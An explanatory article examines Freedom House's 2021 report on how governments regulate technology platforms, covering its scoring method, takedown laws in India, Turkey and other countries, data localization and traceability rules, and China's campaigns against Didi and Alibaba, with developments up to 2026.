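# "The Global Drive to Control Big Tech": Freedom House's 2021 report on how governments regulate technology platforms

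## What is the report, and how were its figures reached?

*Freedom on the Net* is a yearly study of human rights online by Freedom House, a US nonprofit founded in 1941 that promotes democracy and human rights. The eleventh edition, published in September 2021, opens with a long essay by Adrian Shahbaz and Allie Funk, *The Global Drive to Control Big Tech*. They counted at least 48 governments, out of 70, that had moved to regulate technology companies within a year, and concluded that many of the new rules strengthened the state and did little for users.

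At the time, Shahbaz directed Freedom House's work on technology and democracy, and Funk was a senior research analyst in the same field, according to Freedom House's *Acknowledgements* (2021). Funk later led that work, including *Freedom on the Net*, until 2025, according to the Freedom House staff profile *Allie Funk*. Kian Vesteinsson, a research analyst on the 2021 edition, wrote the 2026 edition.

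### The argument and its vocabulary

Shahbaz and Funk argue that power over life online is shifting from companies to states, and that users suffer when neither is accountable. They also criticize the hands-off approach of the United States, which they say let a few firms watch and influence billions of people and left room for data misuse and political manipulation. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Facebook, Twitter and other companies deactivated the accounts of the outgoing president, Donald Trump. Many people welcomed the decision, but the companies had no clear or consistent rule for politicians' speech, and the episode strengthened the case for outside oversight.

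So the dispute is over what kind of oversight there should be. A government that can order content removed without going to court, or collect user data without independent checks, has taken over the companies' power without protecting users any better. In Freedom House's press release for the edition, *Global Battle over Internet Regulation Has Major Implications for Human Rights* (2021), Shahbaz said regulation should stop power from gathering in a few hands, "whether in government or the private sector".

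The essay sorts the new measures into three fields: content, data and competition. Each has its own vocabulary.

Content rules apply to platforms, which are online services that carry material their users post, such as social networks, video sites and messaging apps. Content moderation means a platform deciding whether to remove, label, restrict or keep that material. A takedown order is a demand from a court or government body that a platform remove particular content. Safe harbour protects a platform from legal liability for what its users post, usually on stated conditions. Some laws also require a platform to keep an in-country representative, a person or legal entity that the authorities there can fine or prosecute. A recommendation system is the algorithm that chooses and ranks what each user sees.

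Data localization is a legal duty to store users' data on servers inside the country. End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, not the company that carries it. Traceability is a duty to identify who first sent a message. In Shahbaz and Funk's view, a company could not do this without in effect dismantling end-to-end encryption. Interoperability, a term from competition policy, is the ability of competing services to work together so that users can switch between them or communicate across them.

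Shahbaz and Funk judge all three fields by the standard of rights-respecting regulation. Such regulation restrains companies, but also uses courts, transparency, appeals and independent oversight to restrain the state.

### From 21 questions to a score

The 2021 edition covered 70 countries, home to 88 percent of the world's internet users. Its coverage period ran from June 2020 to May 2021. More than 80 analysts and advisers took part.

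The report's country scores come from a fixed checklist, Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2021 Methodology Questions* (2021), which has 21 questions in three groups. Five questions on obstacles to access are worth 25 points and cover infrastructure, price, shutdowns, the choice of internet providers and the independence of regulators. Eight questions on limits on content are worth 35 points and cover blocking, forced deletion, self-censorship, propaganda and the freedom to organise. The last eight, on violations of user rights, are worth 40 points and include prison terms for online speech, surveillance, physical violence and hacking. Each question is worth three to six points, and more points mean more freedom. Countries scoring 70 or above are rated Free, those scoring 40 to 69 Partly Free, and those scoring 39 or below Not Free.

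At least one outside researcher or organisation proposed the scores for each country. According to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology*, staff trained these contributors, who drafted the scores and a narrative report. The contributors then defended their drafts at a regional meeting, where participants criticised and adjusted one another's scores. Finally, staff reviewed every score to keep a 3 in one country comparable with a 3 in another.

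Platform regulation accounts for only a small part of the score. The questions closest to it are worth 18 of the 100 points: forced deletion (4), transparency, proportionality and appeal (4), anonymity and encryption (4), and companies' handling of user data, including localization (6). Even a harsh platform law could therefore lower a country's score by only a few points in a year, while a coup or a violent election can lower it in nearly every group of questions at once.

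Myanmar's score fell by 14 points, the largest drop Freedom House had recorded since the project began. After the February 2021 coup, the military cut internet connections every night until April and suspended mobile data from March. It also blocked social media, revoked the licences of independent online outlets, forced service providers to hand over personal data and seized the telecommunications infrastructure. Protesters and ordinary users suffered assaults and enforced disappearances. The scores of Belarus and Uganda each fell by seven points around disputed elections.

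These three declines, the year's worst, came from the actions of soldiers and police and from internet shutdowns, and Shahbaz and Funk hardly mention new platform laws in their account of them. This fits poorly with their claim that governments' growing authority over technology firms contributed to an assault on free expression, which in turn caused global internet freedom to decline for an eleventh year running. Platform regulation may well have lowered other scores, but the global decline doesn't show by how much.

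Scores fell in 30 countries and rose in 18. Iceland ranked first, followed by Estonia and Costa Rica. The United States ranked twelfth after its score fell for the fifth consecutive year, and China was last for the seventh year in a row.

China is still at the bottom, tied with Iran and Myanmar at 9 in the 2026 edition, as Bianet reported in *Türkiye internet özgürlüğünde Avrupa’nın son sırasında* (2026). The same article ranks Turkey last among the European countries covered. Russia scored 16, according to *Freedom on the Net 2026* (2026), a news item by the editorial team of vpnlab.io, a site about VPNs, which people use to get around blocking.

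### What the 48 countries did

The headline figure is the number of countries whose authorities took legal or administrative action on technology companies in at least one of the three fields. It is not based on the scores. Shahbaz and Funk found 24 countries with new content rules, 38 with reforms on user data and 21 with competition measures.

Those numbers add up to 83, which is 35 more than the 48 countries that acted, because a country is counted once for each field it acted in. A country that acted in two fields adds one to that excess, and a country that acted in all three adds two. If the counts are exact, between 18 and 35 of the 48 governments therefore acted in more than one field. More than half of the 70 countries acted on data, more than in either of the other fields.

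The bar for inclusion was low. A country counted under content if it had "passed or announced" new rules, and under competition even if it had only proposed action. The essay's examples range from India's binding rules for social media to a British bill that had not yet passed. Some fall outside the coverage period, such as Australia's Online Safety Act, adopted in June 2021, and a decree on content moderation that Brazil's president signed that September. A reader trying to reconstruct the 48 from these examples would have to guess which ones belong.

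The tally includes measures that Shahbaz and Funk praise. Ecuador's data protection law, which they rank among the most robust in Latin America, adds one country to the data count. So does Egypt's, which places the new data agency under a board that includes security and intelligence officials. The figure of 48 therefore shows how many governments were active in regulating tech companies, not how many were repressive. Shahbaz and Funk do say that most of the new measures shift state duties onto private firms without securing greater rights for users. But the essay doesn't tally good and bad measures, so "most" depends on their reading of the cases.

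The repression totals are a different kind of number, since every entry in them is an abuse in Freedom House's eyes:

- In 56 countries, a record 80 percent of those covered, officials arrested or convicted people for online speech. (A caption in the essay has 55, for social media posts in particular.)
- Governments in at least 20 countries shut off the internet.
- In 21 countries they blocked social media or messaging platforms, mostly around protests and elections.
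- People in 41 countries suffered physical attacks over what they had done online, also a record.
- Authorities in at least 45 countries were suspected of having advanced spyware or tools for extracting data from devices.

These totals require less judgement than a score does, because a shutdown either happened or did not. The exception is the spyware figure, which rests on suspicion. The totals also hide differences in scale. A country counts once in the first total, whether its courts convicted one blogger or thousands of people. In the second, Ethiopia, whose nationwide shutdown in July 2020 lasted at least 15 days, counts the same as India, where a single shutdown in Delhi affected more than 50 million mobile subscribers. The totals also include only what researchers could document, and documentation is harder in the places where reporting is most dangerous.

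### Money and judgement

The donors to the 2021 edition were Amazon, Google, Verizon, the Dutch foreign ministry, the Internet Society, the Lilly Endowment, the New York Community Trust and the US State Department's bureau for democracy and human rights. This is a conflict of interest, because Amazon and Google are among the companies that the new rules bind, and the State Department belongs to a government that the study grades alongside its rivals. Freedom House says it is committed to editorial independence and that donors do not influence its research priorities, findings or recommendations.

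Outsiders cannot directly check that assurance, but the essay offers some indirect evidence against crude favouritism towards the donors. Shahbaz and Funk blame American laissez-faire for much of the trouble, support stronger competition enforcement, and cite French fines on Google and Amazon as examples of protecting users' data. They also report the fifth straight decline in the US score. Subtler influence would be much harder to detect, for instance on which topics get a chapter or on how wary Shahbaz and Funk are of takedown duties that companies also dislike.

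The scores also depend on the judgement of the people who award the points. Freedom House has another index, *Freedom in the World*, which scores countries on political rights and civil liberties. *Freedom in the World 2024 Methodology* (2024) concedes that "an element of subjectivity is unavoidable" in that index. Freedom House addresses this with a consistent method and review meetings at which analysts have to defend their proposed scores. The internet scores of 2021 came from the same kind of procedure, so the concession should hold for them too.

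The scores can be wrong in two ways. The first is noise, since two careful researchers can look at the same facts and award 2 and 3 points out of 4. Such differences may partly cancel out over 21 questions, but a change of a point or two is still weak evidence of a real change. A fall of 14 points is harder to explain as noise. The second is shared bias. If the experts have similar politics or sources, meeting to discuss the scores will not correct the bias and may even make them more confident.

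India's government has made an accusation of this second sort. The columnist Aakar Patel recounts in *How Free Is India Today?* (2026) that as India fell in various global indices, the government first blamed their methodology and then their motives. Patel describes a quarrel with Freedom House over its democracy scores, not over *Freedom on the Net*. Simple hostility doesn't easily explain even those scores, since India got 34 of 40 points for political rights, including full marks for free and fair elections, according to Patel's *Despite Govt Claims, Why India Not Even ‘Partly Free’* (2026).

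Such disputes are harder to settle because readers cannot always look up who drafted a country's scores. The researchers for 20 of the 70 countries in the 2021 edition asked Freedom House, with good reason, to withhold their names. Those 20 include China, Russia and India, three of the countries that matter most to the argument.

### Why the 2026 edition is not a simple sequel

The study has since shrunk. Hendrix and Jahangir (2026), in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure*, report that the US government had funded a substantial part of it for years, and that cuts under the second Trump administration led to large layoffs at Freedom House. Google and the Dutch foreign ministry still supported the 2026 edition.

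The cuts changed how Freedom House produces the scores. For the 2025 edition, which still covered 72 countries, staff reviewed the scores themselves and consulted independent experts on most of them. Staff also wrote short summaries to replace the full reports by outside authors. The Russian chapter of Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025) includes a note that it was abridged because of budget constraints. In 2026 Freedom House paused coverage of 34 countries, which left 38. Vesteinsson said at the launch event, recorded in Hendrix's *Freedom House Charts 'Seismic Shifts' on the Global Internet* (2026), that the remaining countries hold about 71 percent of the world's internet users.

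| | 2021 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage period | June 2020 to May 2021 | June 2025 to May 2026 |
| Countries | 70 | 38 |
| Share of internet users | 88% | about 71% |
| Country texts | Outside authors' full reports | Staff-written summaries, outside experts on some |
| Scores fell / rose | 30 / 18 | 16 / 8 |

The 2021 and 2026 figures cover different groups of countries, so their percentages can't be compared directly. Freedom House dropped nearly half the countries but only about a fifth of the users, so the remaining countries are much more populous on average, and scores in the dropped countries may not have changed in the same way. Dividing the last row by the number of countries shows that scores fell in 43 percent of countries in 2021 and 42 percent in 2026, but this doesn't establish a steady rate of decline. Counts of governments, such as "48 of 70" in 2021 and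 "10 of 38" in 2026, have the same limitation.

Comparing one country's scores across editions is safer. The three status bands are the same as in 2021, and the 2025 edition still used 21 questions. But the guidance under those questions has changed, now mentioning traceability and generative AI by name, and different people award the points. Ranks are the least comparable across editions. Taiwan ranked fifth among 70 countries in 2021 and third among 38 in 2026, and the smaller field alone could explain the rise.

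## How do content rules give governments control over online speech?

The content laws that most worried Shahbaz and Funk have similar features. They ban vague categories of speech, set short deadlines, require platforms to have someone in the country whom the authorities can punish, impose escalating penalties and push platforms towards automated removal. Such a law works by heavily penalizing platforms that refuse to comply, and it can do so without mentioning criticism of the government.

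Suppose an official orders a platform to remove a post that mocks a minister. One post matters so little to the company that even a small risk is a reason to delete it. If the law bans something definite, such as selling drugs, the company's lawyers can see that the order is baseless and expect to win in court. If it bans anything that disturbs public order, they can't predict what a judge would decide. A short deadline forces the platform to act before any judge can rule. If the company must have a representative in the country, that employee could be sent to prison, which is a much stronger threat than fining a large company. Escalating penalties add to the pressure the longer the platform refuses. When removal is automated, no one at the platform has a chance to object before the post is deleted.

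Unless a law also penalises wrongful removal, a platform may face heavy penalties for keeping an unlawful post but none for deleting a lawful one. A cautious company will therefore delete more than the law requires.

### A takedown order under India's 2021 rules

India's 2021 IT Rules contain nearly all of these parts. In *Government notifies Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules* (2021), the government's Press Information Bureau justified them by citing growing concern about transparency, accountability and users' rights in digital media. It also said the government had consulted the public at length.

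The rules have force in India because platforms that break them can lose safe harbour, their protection under Section 79 of the Information Technology Act from liability for users' posts. Rediff's *'No anarchic freedom'* (2025) explains that Section 79(3)(b) withdraws this protection from a platform that fails to remove unlawful content after the government notifies it. A platform that ignores a notice can therefore face legal action over the post itself.

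Under India's rules, a court or government agency could issue an order telling a platform that a post was unlawful, and the platform had 36 hours to comply. The possible grounds were broad. *Analysis of the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code)*, by the Indian digital rights group SFLC.in, lists threats to India's sovereignty, security or public order, damage to its relations with friendly countries, indecent or immoral content, defamation, incitement, contempt of court, and anything else that breaks a law in force.

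Platforms with at least five million users in India must also deploy AI-based moderation tools, open an office in the country, and appoint three local officers. One of these, the chief compliance officer, is responsible for meeting the deadline. According to Shahbaz and Funk, this officer can be held personally liable for a failure and face up to seven years in prison.

PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review* shows that India's 2011 rules already gave platforms 36 hours to comply with a court or government order. The 2021 rules mainly changed who would face the consequences if a company refused.

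Shahbaz and Funk credit the rules with some improvements. When a large platform removes a user's content, it must notify the user, clearly justify the decision and offer an appeal. But they expect the threat of prosecution to outweigh these gains, because it makes companies less willing to resist improper orders. They also warn that government supporters could use the new complaint system to get critical posts removed.

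In February 2021, during large farmers' protests against proposed agricultural reforms, India's government ordered Twitter to remove the accounts of journalists and activists. Twitter at first decided to comply in full, then reversed itself. Over the following months, police opened inquiries and visited its offices, and its employees faced threats of criminal charges. Officials also claimed that Twitter had lost its safe harbour, and pressed it to stop flagging manipulated content that the ruling party had shared. That spring, the government ordered Facebook, Instagram and Twitter to remove criticism of its handling of a deadly wave of COVID-19.

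The new rules made such pressure easier to apply by giving the authorities a named officer to hold responsible. They didn't cause the dispute, which had begun before the government announced them on 25 February.

### Turkey, Indonesia and Russia

Turkey's law, in force since October 2020, relies more on money and access to the market. Platforms with over a million daily users must remove content deemed "offensive" within 48 hours of notification. They must also appoint a Turkish national as their representative or set up a local legal entity, which courts can fine if the platform disobeys removal orders. Penalties for defying the law escalate from fines to an advertising ban and then to bandwidth cuts of up to 90 percent. A cut that deep makes a video or photo service almost useless, while allowing the government to say it hasn't blocked the service.

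Most of the companies set up a local entity, though some promised not to change their moderation policies. That promise is hard to keep once the authorities can fine a local entity. When companies resisted parts of the law, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan accused them of "digital fascism" and promoted a state-owned messaging service as an alternative.

Indonesia's Ministerial Regulation 5, of November 2020, gives platforms four hours to remove prohibited content in "urgent" cases and 24 hours in all others, with no exception for small platforms. Prohibited content includes anything that breaks a domestic law, causes anxiety in the community or disturbs public order. Indonesian authorities had already used existing laws to censor LGBT+ content, criticism of Islam and commentary on independence for Papua. Shahbaz and Funk doubt that any but the largest companies can meet the deadlines. They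 also expect companies to turn to automated monitoring, which often removes too much content or removes it inconsistently.

| | India (2021) | Turkey (2020) | Indonesia (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms covered | All; extra duties from 5 million users | Over 1 million daily users | All sizes |
| Time to comply | 36 hours | 48 hours | 4 or 24 hours |
| Local presence | Office and three officers | Turkish national or legal entity | Registration |
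| Main penalties | Loss of safe harbour, prison for an officer | Fines, advertising ban, bandwidth cuts | Blocking, loss of licence |

In January 2021, Russia added to its already complicated rules with a law that introduced fines for platforms that fail to remove content the state considers illegal. A February law reinforced platforms' duty to find and remove banned material and required them to coordinate moderation decisions with the federal regulator, Roskomnadzor. In March, Roskomnadzor slowed Twitter's traffic. Shahbaz and Funk say Twitter had not fully complied with orders to remove information about protests against the detention of the opposition leader Aleksey Navalny.

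Governments can put the same pressure on companies that don't host the speech. In September 2021, as voting began in Russia's parliamentary elections, Apple and Google gave in to government demands and removed an app made by Navalny's allies from their stores. The app told voters which candidate had the best chance of beating the ruling party's. Shahbaz and Funk treat the episode as part of a global pattern in their Los Angeles Times op-ed, *Governments are coming for Big Tech*. The timing mattered because a court victory after the election would have done little for the app's makers.

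### Laws that stop platforms from moderating

Some governments have instead restricted what platforms may remove. In December 2020 President Vladimir Putin signed a law that lets Russian authorities block platforms for restricting content from state news outlets. The law cited cases in which Twitter, Facebook and YouTube had "censored" outlets such as RT and RIA Novosti. A few weeks after the platforms banned Donald Trump, the Russian parliament announced plans to fine companies that blocked users illegally. Platforms in Russia could therefore be punished both for leaving up information about protests and for acting against state media.

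Mexico's draft bill combined the two techniques. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador had called social media companies "global institutions of censorship", and the Senate majority leader then proposed letting the regulator overturn moderation decisions and restore accounts without going to court. But the bill would also have required platforms to restrict whatever the regulator deemed hateful, false or a threat to public order, with fines of up to $4.4 million. The Mexican Congress never passed it.

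In September 2021, Brazilian President Jair Bolsonaro signed a provisional measure that let platforms restrict posts and accounts only in narrow circumstances, such as for nudity or violence or on a court order. Provisional measures take effect at once but need the approval of Congress to last. The permitted grounds did not include health misinformation or false claims about elections, and Shahbaz and Funk point out that Bolsonaro spread both. About a week later, on 14 September, a Supreme Court judge suspended the measure and the president of the Senate sent it back, which ended its legal force.

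These measures responded to a real grievance over how the companies treated politicians, but they gave the government the final decision. Under the Mexican draft, an official would have decided both what platforms had to keep up and what they had to remove. In their op-ed, Shahbaz and Funk add that bans on moderation could let propaganda and threats of violence drown out real debate.

Nigeria's government had no such law, but it still punished a platform for moderating content. It blocked Twitter in June 2021, after the company removed incendiary posts by President Muhammadu Buhari, and officials moved to Koo, an Indian rival. The government lifted the block about seven months later, in January 2022, saying that Twitter had agreed to set up a legal entity in Nigeria and appoint a representative. By blocking Twitter, the government thus obtained the kind of local presence that Turkey got through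 legislation.

### India since 2021: more officials, less time

India later tightened its rules considerably, and the largest change was to who could send an order. Section 69A of the Information Technology Act lets the central government block content on limited grounds, such as security and public order. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court upheld this power and its safeguards. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists the safeguards as written reasons, a senior official to issue the order, notice to the user where possible, and review by a committee.

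In India, 99 officials could take part in ordering removals until 2023, but only two ministries could make the final decision, according to The Wire's *X Asked to Take Down '1,400 Posts or Accounts'*, which summarises a Reuters review of court filings. In October 2023 the IT ministry told all central and state agencies, including the police, that they could send notices under Section 79(3)(b) for anything prohibited under any law. The ministry said this would make removal more effective. The home ministry's cybercrime unit then built Sahyog, an online portal that officials use to send notices to platforms.

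X, formerly Twitter, refused to join the portal and took the government to court in Karnataka. The railway ministry had ordered it to remove posts, including news coverage, about a stampede that killed 18 people at New Delhi's main station. The cybercrime unit also objected to allegedly fabricated images of the home minister's son beside a woman in a bikini, because they "dishonour prominent office bearers and VIPs". X removed one of the three posts. The government submitted a 92-page report on nearly 300 posts it considered unlawful, including hoaxes and child sexual abuse material.

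The Karnataka High Court rejected X's petition on 24 September 2025. Justice M. Nagaprasanna held that every country regulates social media, that Sahyog helps fight cybercrime, and that regulation protects dignity, especially in cases of offences against women. Rediff reports that he also criticised X for obeying takedown orders in the United States while refusing similar ones in India.

These points don't answer X's main objection, which was about the legal route. X argues that Section 79 only sets out when a platform loses its immunity and doesn't empower officials to order removals. It says they have to use Section 69A and follow its safeguards. According to X's appeal, the judge thought the 2015 precedent no longer applied because the 2021 rules had replaced those of 2011. X replies that the sections of the Act have not changed. *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC's decision upholding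 Sahyog portal*, a column in The Leaflet, criticizes the 351-page judgment for "paying lip service" to the constitutional limits on restricting speech.

X's appeal also contains the clearest figures on compliance. Thyagarajan reports in *Complied with 91% of 29,118 takedown requests* that X received 29,118 removal requests from the Indian government between January and June 2025 and complied with 26,641, or 91.49 percent. X offered the figures to show that it respects Indian law. They also show that even the company that fights the system most openly rarely refuses a request, though many of the requests may have been proper. The Wire's much lower figure, about 1,400 posts or accounts between March 2024 and June 2025, also comes from X's filings and must count something narrower.

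The government did accept some limits. An October 2025 amendment allows only senior officials to send notices, which in the police means a deputy inspector general or above. Notices must specify the unlawful content precisely, and higher-level officials must review them periodically, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). Human Rights Watch objects that the amendment also formalised Sahyog, with little transparency and even fewer safeguards.

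In February 2026, India's government cut the deadline for removing illegal content from 36 hours to three. The law firm Hogan Lovells summarizes the other changes in *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026). Realistic AI-generated images, audio and video must carry a prominent label and permanent markers of origin. Large platforms must ask users whether their content is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answers. Services that offer AI generation tools must use automated and other technical means to stop people from using those tools to make or share unlawful material.

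There is a strong case for fast removal when the content is a fraud or an intimate image shared without consent, since much of the harm comes in the first hours. But the same three-hour deadline applies to satire, where the legal question is harder and delay does little harm.

The volume of removal requests makes careful review even harder. Government bodies submitted about 298,000 web addresses for removal from March to July 2026, 82 percent of them from the states, according to *Govt sought removal of 2.44 lakh URLs in five months* (Mishra, 2026). That is nearly 2,000 a day across all platforms, or about 240 in every three-hour window.

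Meta's figures are far larger. Surya and Usmani report in *Blocked, never told why* that the company restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, up from 28,000 a year earlier. Only Indonesia had more, with 20.6 million. Meta's figures and the government's cover different periods, and the government's count may leave out some orders, but individual requests can hardly explain a gap of this size. Automated removal of copies plausibly could. The government disputes reports of automated blocking by Meta, and says that the technical link between Meta and government systems dates from 2025 and was Meta's idea.

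What the removed posts contained is also disputed. The government says most takedowns of the past two years concerned financial fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences against women and children. The Software Freedom Law Centre, the group behind SFLC.in, found that most of the content removed after a youth protest movement in May 2026 was political. Both could be true, since the government's claim covers a much longer period. Outsiders can't easily check, because a freedom-of-information request about Sahyog notices went unanswered.

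Individual cases at least show that political speech is affected. In late 2026 the film critic Prashanth Rangaswamy posted satire about a party's position on a bill to redraw constituencies, and X restricted it within hours at the IT ministry's request. Instagram removed a video that Raman Kumar, a user in Delhi, had posted about quotas for women from disadvantaged castes and tribes. He never learned who had asked for its removal and had no way to appeal.

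Fast removal also makes it harder to check who sent a notice. In November 2026, X told the Delhi High Court that an impostor had sent it notices in the name of the Delhi police, according to Webindia123's *Delhi HC disposes of IFF, SFLC pleas* (2026). The same month, LiveLaw (2026) reports, the court agreed to hear the legal news site's challenge to mandatory automated blocking, after Instagram restricted two of its videos about Supreme Court proceedings.

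The main question, whether Sahyog is lawful, remains undecided. On 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court stayed X's appeal and three related cases while it considered a government request that the Court take them over, according to Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. Meanwhile, X was asking the Gujarat High Court to change a direction requiring X to join the portal, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026).

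Users have had more success on a narrower point, the right to see takedown notices. In August 2026 a police superintendent in Haryana had Facebook disable the page of a news company, Haryana 24 News Network. The police said that one of its directors, who was accused in an extortion case, was using the page to intimidate the victim. The company received no notice. Bar & Bench's *Social media users must be given copy of takedown order* reports that the Punjab and Haryana High Court set the order aside on 5 October because the officer was too junior to issue it. The judge also ruled that the authorities must give the user a copy of any notice they send to a platform. He conceded that the rules don't explicitly require this, but held that natural justice does. Mehta's *'Social Media Users Must Get Copies Of Content Blocking Orders'* adds that the court ordered the page restored within 24 hours.

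The ruling shows a gap in the notice and appeal rights that Shahbaz and Funk welcomed in 2021. The judge refused to send the company back to Facebook's own complaint system because a user can't properly contest a government notice without seeing it. In early December the IT ministry followed with an advisory asking platforms to share takedown notices with affected users, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). The advisory does not cover blocking orders under Section 69A.

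## How do data and competition rules bring companies under state control?

A data or competition law can affect a company's servers, its owners and its right to do business, while a takedown order affects only one post or account. The law's stated purpose, protecting privacy or stopping a dominant company from crushing its rivals, is usually hard to object to. Shahbaz and Funk argue that governments can use such laws to obtain users' information and make companies obey. In their Los Angeles Times op-ed, they call dozens of the new data laws ripe for this kind of exploitation.

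### From a local server to the police

Suppose the police in one country want a journalist's private messages from a foreign platform. The law of the platform's home country often forbids the platform to give data to foreign officials, so the police have to ask that country's government for help, and the government may refuse. If the messages are on a server in their own country, the police can serve an order on the server's operator and raid the building if the operator resists. An independent judge might still stop them, so requiring companies to store data locally is most dangerous where courts are weak.

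Vietnam's draft decree of February 2021 would have required platforms of all sizes to store users' names, identity cards, credit card numbers, biometric files and health records on servers in Vietnam. Officials could have obtained the data on loosely defined grounds of national security or public order. The final decree, issued in August 2022, was softer on foreign companies and used local storage partly as a penalty. They had to store data in Vietnam only if someone had used their service to break the cybersecurity law and they had then failed to cooperate with the authorities.

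Egypt's data protection law, ratified in July 2020, requires a company to have a state licence and a local data protection officer before it can send personal data abroad. The fees are too high for many small and medium-sized firms. Security officials sit on the data agency's board, so a company that refuses them a favour has reason to worry about its licence, though Shahbaz and Funk cite no case of such retaliation.

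Ecuador's law of May 2021 also creates a data agency and regulates data transfers abroad, so neither feature is in itself a sign of state control. The government adopted it nearly two years after a breach exposed the information of more than 20 million people. The law resembles the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but its fines are much lower. It lets people see, correct or delete the information companies hold about them. Shahbaz and Funk praise the law because it restrains companies without giving the state new powers to monitor anyone.

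### Why traceability conflicts with encryption

Police can make little use of a local server if the messages on it are end-to-end encrypted, so some governments also demand a way around the encryption. Pakistan's proposed rules of November 2020 would have required social media companies to set up servers in the country, and those with more than 500,000 users to give investigators personal data in readable form.

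Besides imposing takedown duties, India's 2021 IT Rules require large platforms to trace a message to its "first originator" when the government or a court asks, in cases involving sovereignty, security, public order or sexually explicit content. The government has a real problem to solve, since rumours spread on WhatsApp preceded a series of lynchings in 2018.

When someone forwards a rumour, the phone encrypts it separately for each recipient, so WhatsApp can't tell that two copies are the same message. To trace a copy back to its first sender, it would need a record linking the two. Each phone could, for example, compute a short fingerprint of every message, which the company would store beside the sender's name. Since nobody knows in advance which message the police will ask about, the company would have to do this for everyone. Whoever controlled the records could then look up who had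 sent a known text, such as a protest leaflet.

This would expose ordinary users more reliably than careful criminals. Changing one character of a message changes its fingerprint, and the first person to send a text on WhatsApp may have copied it from somewhere else.

WhatsApp sued the Indian government in May 2021, arguing that the rule violated the constitutional right to privacy. In April 2024 its lawyer told the Delhi High Court that WhatsApp would leave India if it had to break its encryption. The judges adjourned the case without deciding it.

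A Brazilian bill would have imposed a narrower tracing requirement. Messaging services would have had to keep tracing data for three months, but only for messages that more than five users had forwarded and that had reached at least 1,000 accounts. Services would still have had to record data on other messages, because they could not know in advance which ones would spread that far. Shahbaz and Funk conclude that companies would still have had to weaken encryption. They also blame democratic leaders for helping authoritarian ones, citing an October 2020 joint statement in which the governments of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, India and Japan described end-to-end encryption as an obstacle to criminal investigations.

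### China's data laws and the Didi case

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 was the country's first comprehensive attempt to limit how companies collect, store and use personal data. Like Ecuador's law, it draws on the GDPR. Shahbaz and Funk accept that public anger over data scandals had put pressure on the authorities. A March 2021 regulation had already restricted what apps could demand from users, and regulators then accused more than 100 apps of breaking it, including some from Tencent and Baidu.

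Two other laws determine who else gets the data. Under the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, companies must store users' data in China and decrypt it when the authorities ask. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, they need state approval before giving data to a foreign court or police force. Chinese users thus gained protection from apps that collect too much data, but not from the police. Just Security's *Revenge of the State*, a commentary on the 2021 edition, notes the odd result that China limits companies' use of personal data far more than the United States does, while running a pervasive surveillance state.

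In July 2021 the Chinese authorities accused the ride-hailing company Didi of collecting personal information illegally, and its app disappeared from the country's app stores. "The Global Drive to Control Big Tech" mistakenly says that a planned share offering in the United States was cancelled. Didi had started trading in New York on 30 June, a few days before the regulators acted, and it left the exchange in 2022.

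The correct sequence fits a political explanation well, because Didi had reportedly gone ahead with its share listing after regulators urged it to wait. But the privacy complaint also had some basis. When the internet regulator fined Didi about $1.2 billion in July 2022, it found, among other things, that the company had excessively collected 107 million items of passengers' facial recognition data.

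### Alibaba, Ant and Jack Ma

The motive for China's competition campaign is also in question. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised the country's financial regulators at a conference and contradicted senior officials. In November the authorities halted the share offering of Ant Group, the Alibaba affiliate that runs the payment service Alipay. In December they opened a monopoly investigation into Alibaba. Ma stayed out of public view for almost three months, then reappeared in an online video ceremony, where he repeated official themes about public welfare and rural revitalization.

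New competition rules in February 2021 banned price fixing, predatory pricing and the use of algorithms to manipulate the market. In April, regulators fined Alibaba a record $2.8 billion. They also ordered Ant to become a financial holding company, which brought it under stricter banking regulation. Alibaba was also reportedly ordered to sell its media holdings, including its stake in the social media platform Weibo, because the Communist Party feared that the company's influence on public opinion might rival its own.

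Shahbaz and Funk suspect that the government cared more about curbing these companies' independence than about protecting citizens, but some of the evidence is against this. The case against Alibaba was about forcing merchants not to sell on rival sites, which a competition authority in a democracy could also have punished. Ant arranged huge volumes of consumer loans but kept only about 2 percent of them on its own books. This left banks with most of the risk, which could worry a bank regulator with no political motive.

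The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang offers a different explanation in *High Wire* (2024), a book on Chinese technology regulation. She argues that problems with competition, data and labour built up during years of lax enforcement, and that agencies rushed to act and overdid it once the top leadership signalled a change. This explains why regulators took up long-standing complaints all at once, without assuming they invented them.

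The measures probably had different motives. The fine and the restructuring make sense as economic regulation, although their timing looks like retaliation. The reported order to sell media holdings is hard to explain without political motives if the Party's reasons were as described, and Ma's disappearance is even harder to explain without them. The companies had no independent court in which to challenge any of these measures.

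The campaign ended when the leadership wanted growth again. Didi's app returned to app stores in January 2023, the same month Ma agreed to give up control of Ant. In July 2023 regulators fined Ant nearly $1 billion and said they had dealt with most of the prominent problems in the platforms' financial businesses. In February 2025 Ma sat in the audience at Xi Jinping's meeting with private entrepreneurs. The laws remain in force, so the state can start another campaign whenever it chooses.

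### Russia: from fining platforms to replacing them

In April 2021 Russia's competition agency opened a case against Google over its dominance in video hosting. The agency objected to how YouTube, which Google owns, blocked accounts and deleted content, calling the process opaque and unpredictable, so it was using competition law to contest content moderation. The government was demanding at the same time that YouTube remove videos by opposition activists, but the timing is weaker evidence of an attempt to control the platform than the complaint is, since YouTube was dominant and regulators in several democracies were investigating Google too. The agency fined Google 2 billion roubles in July 2022.

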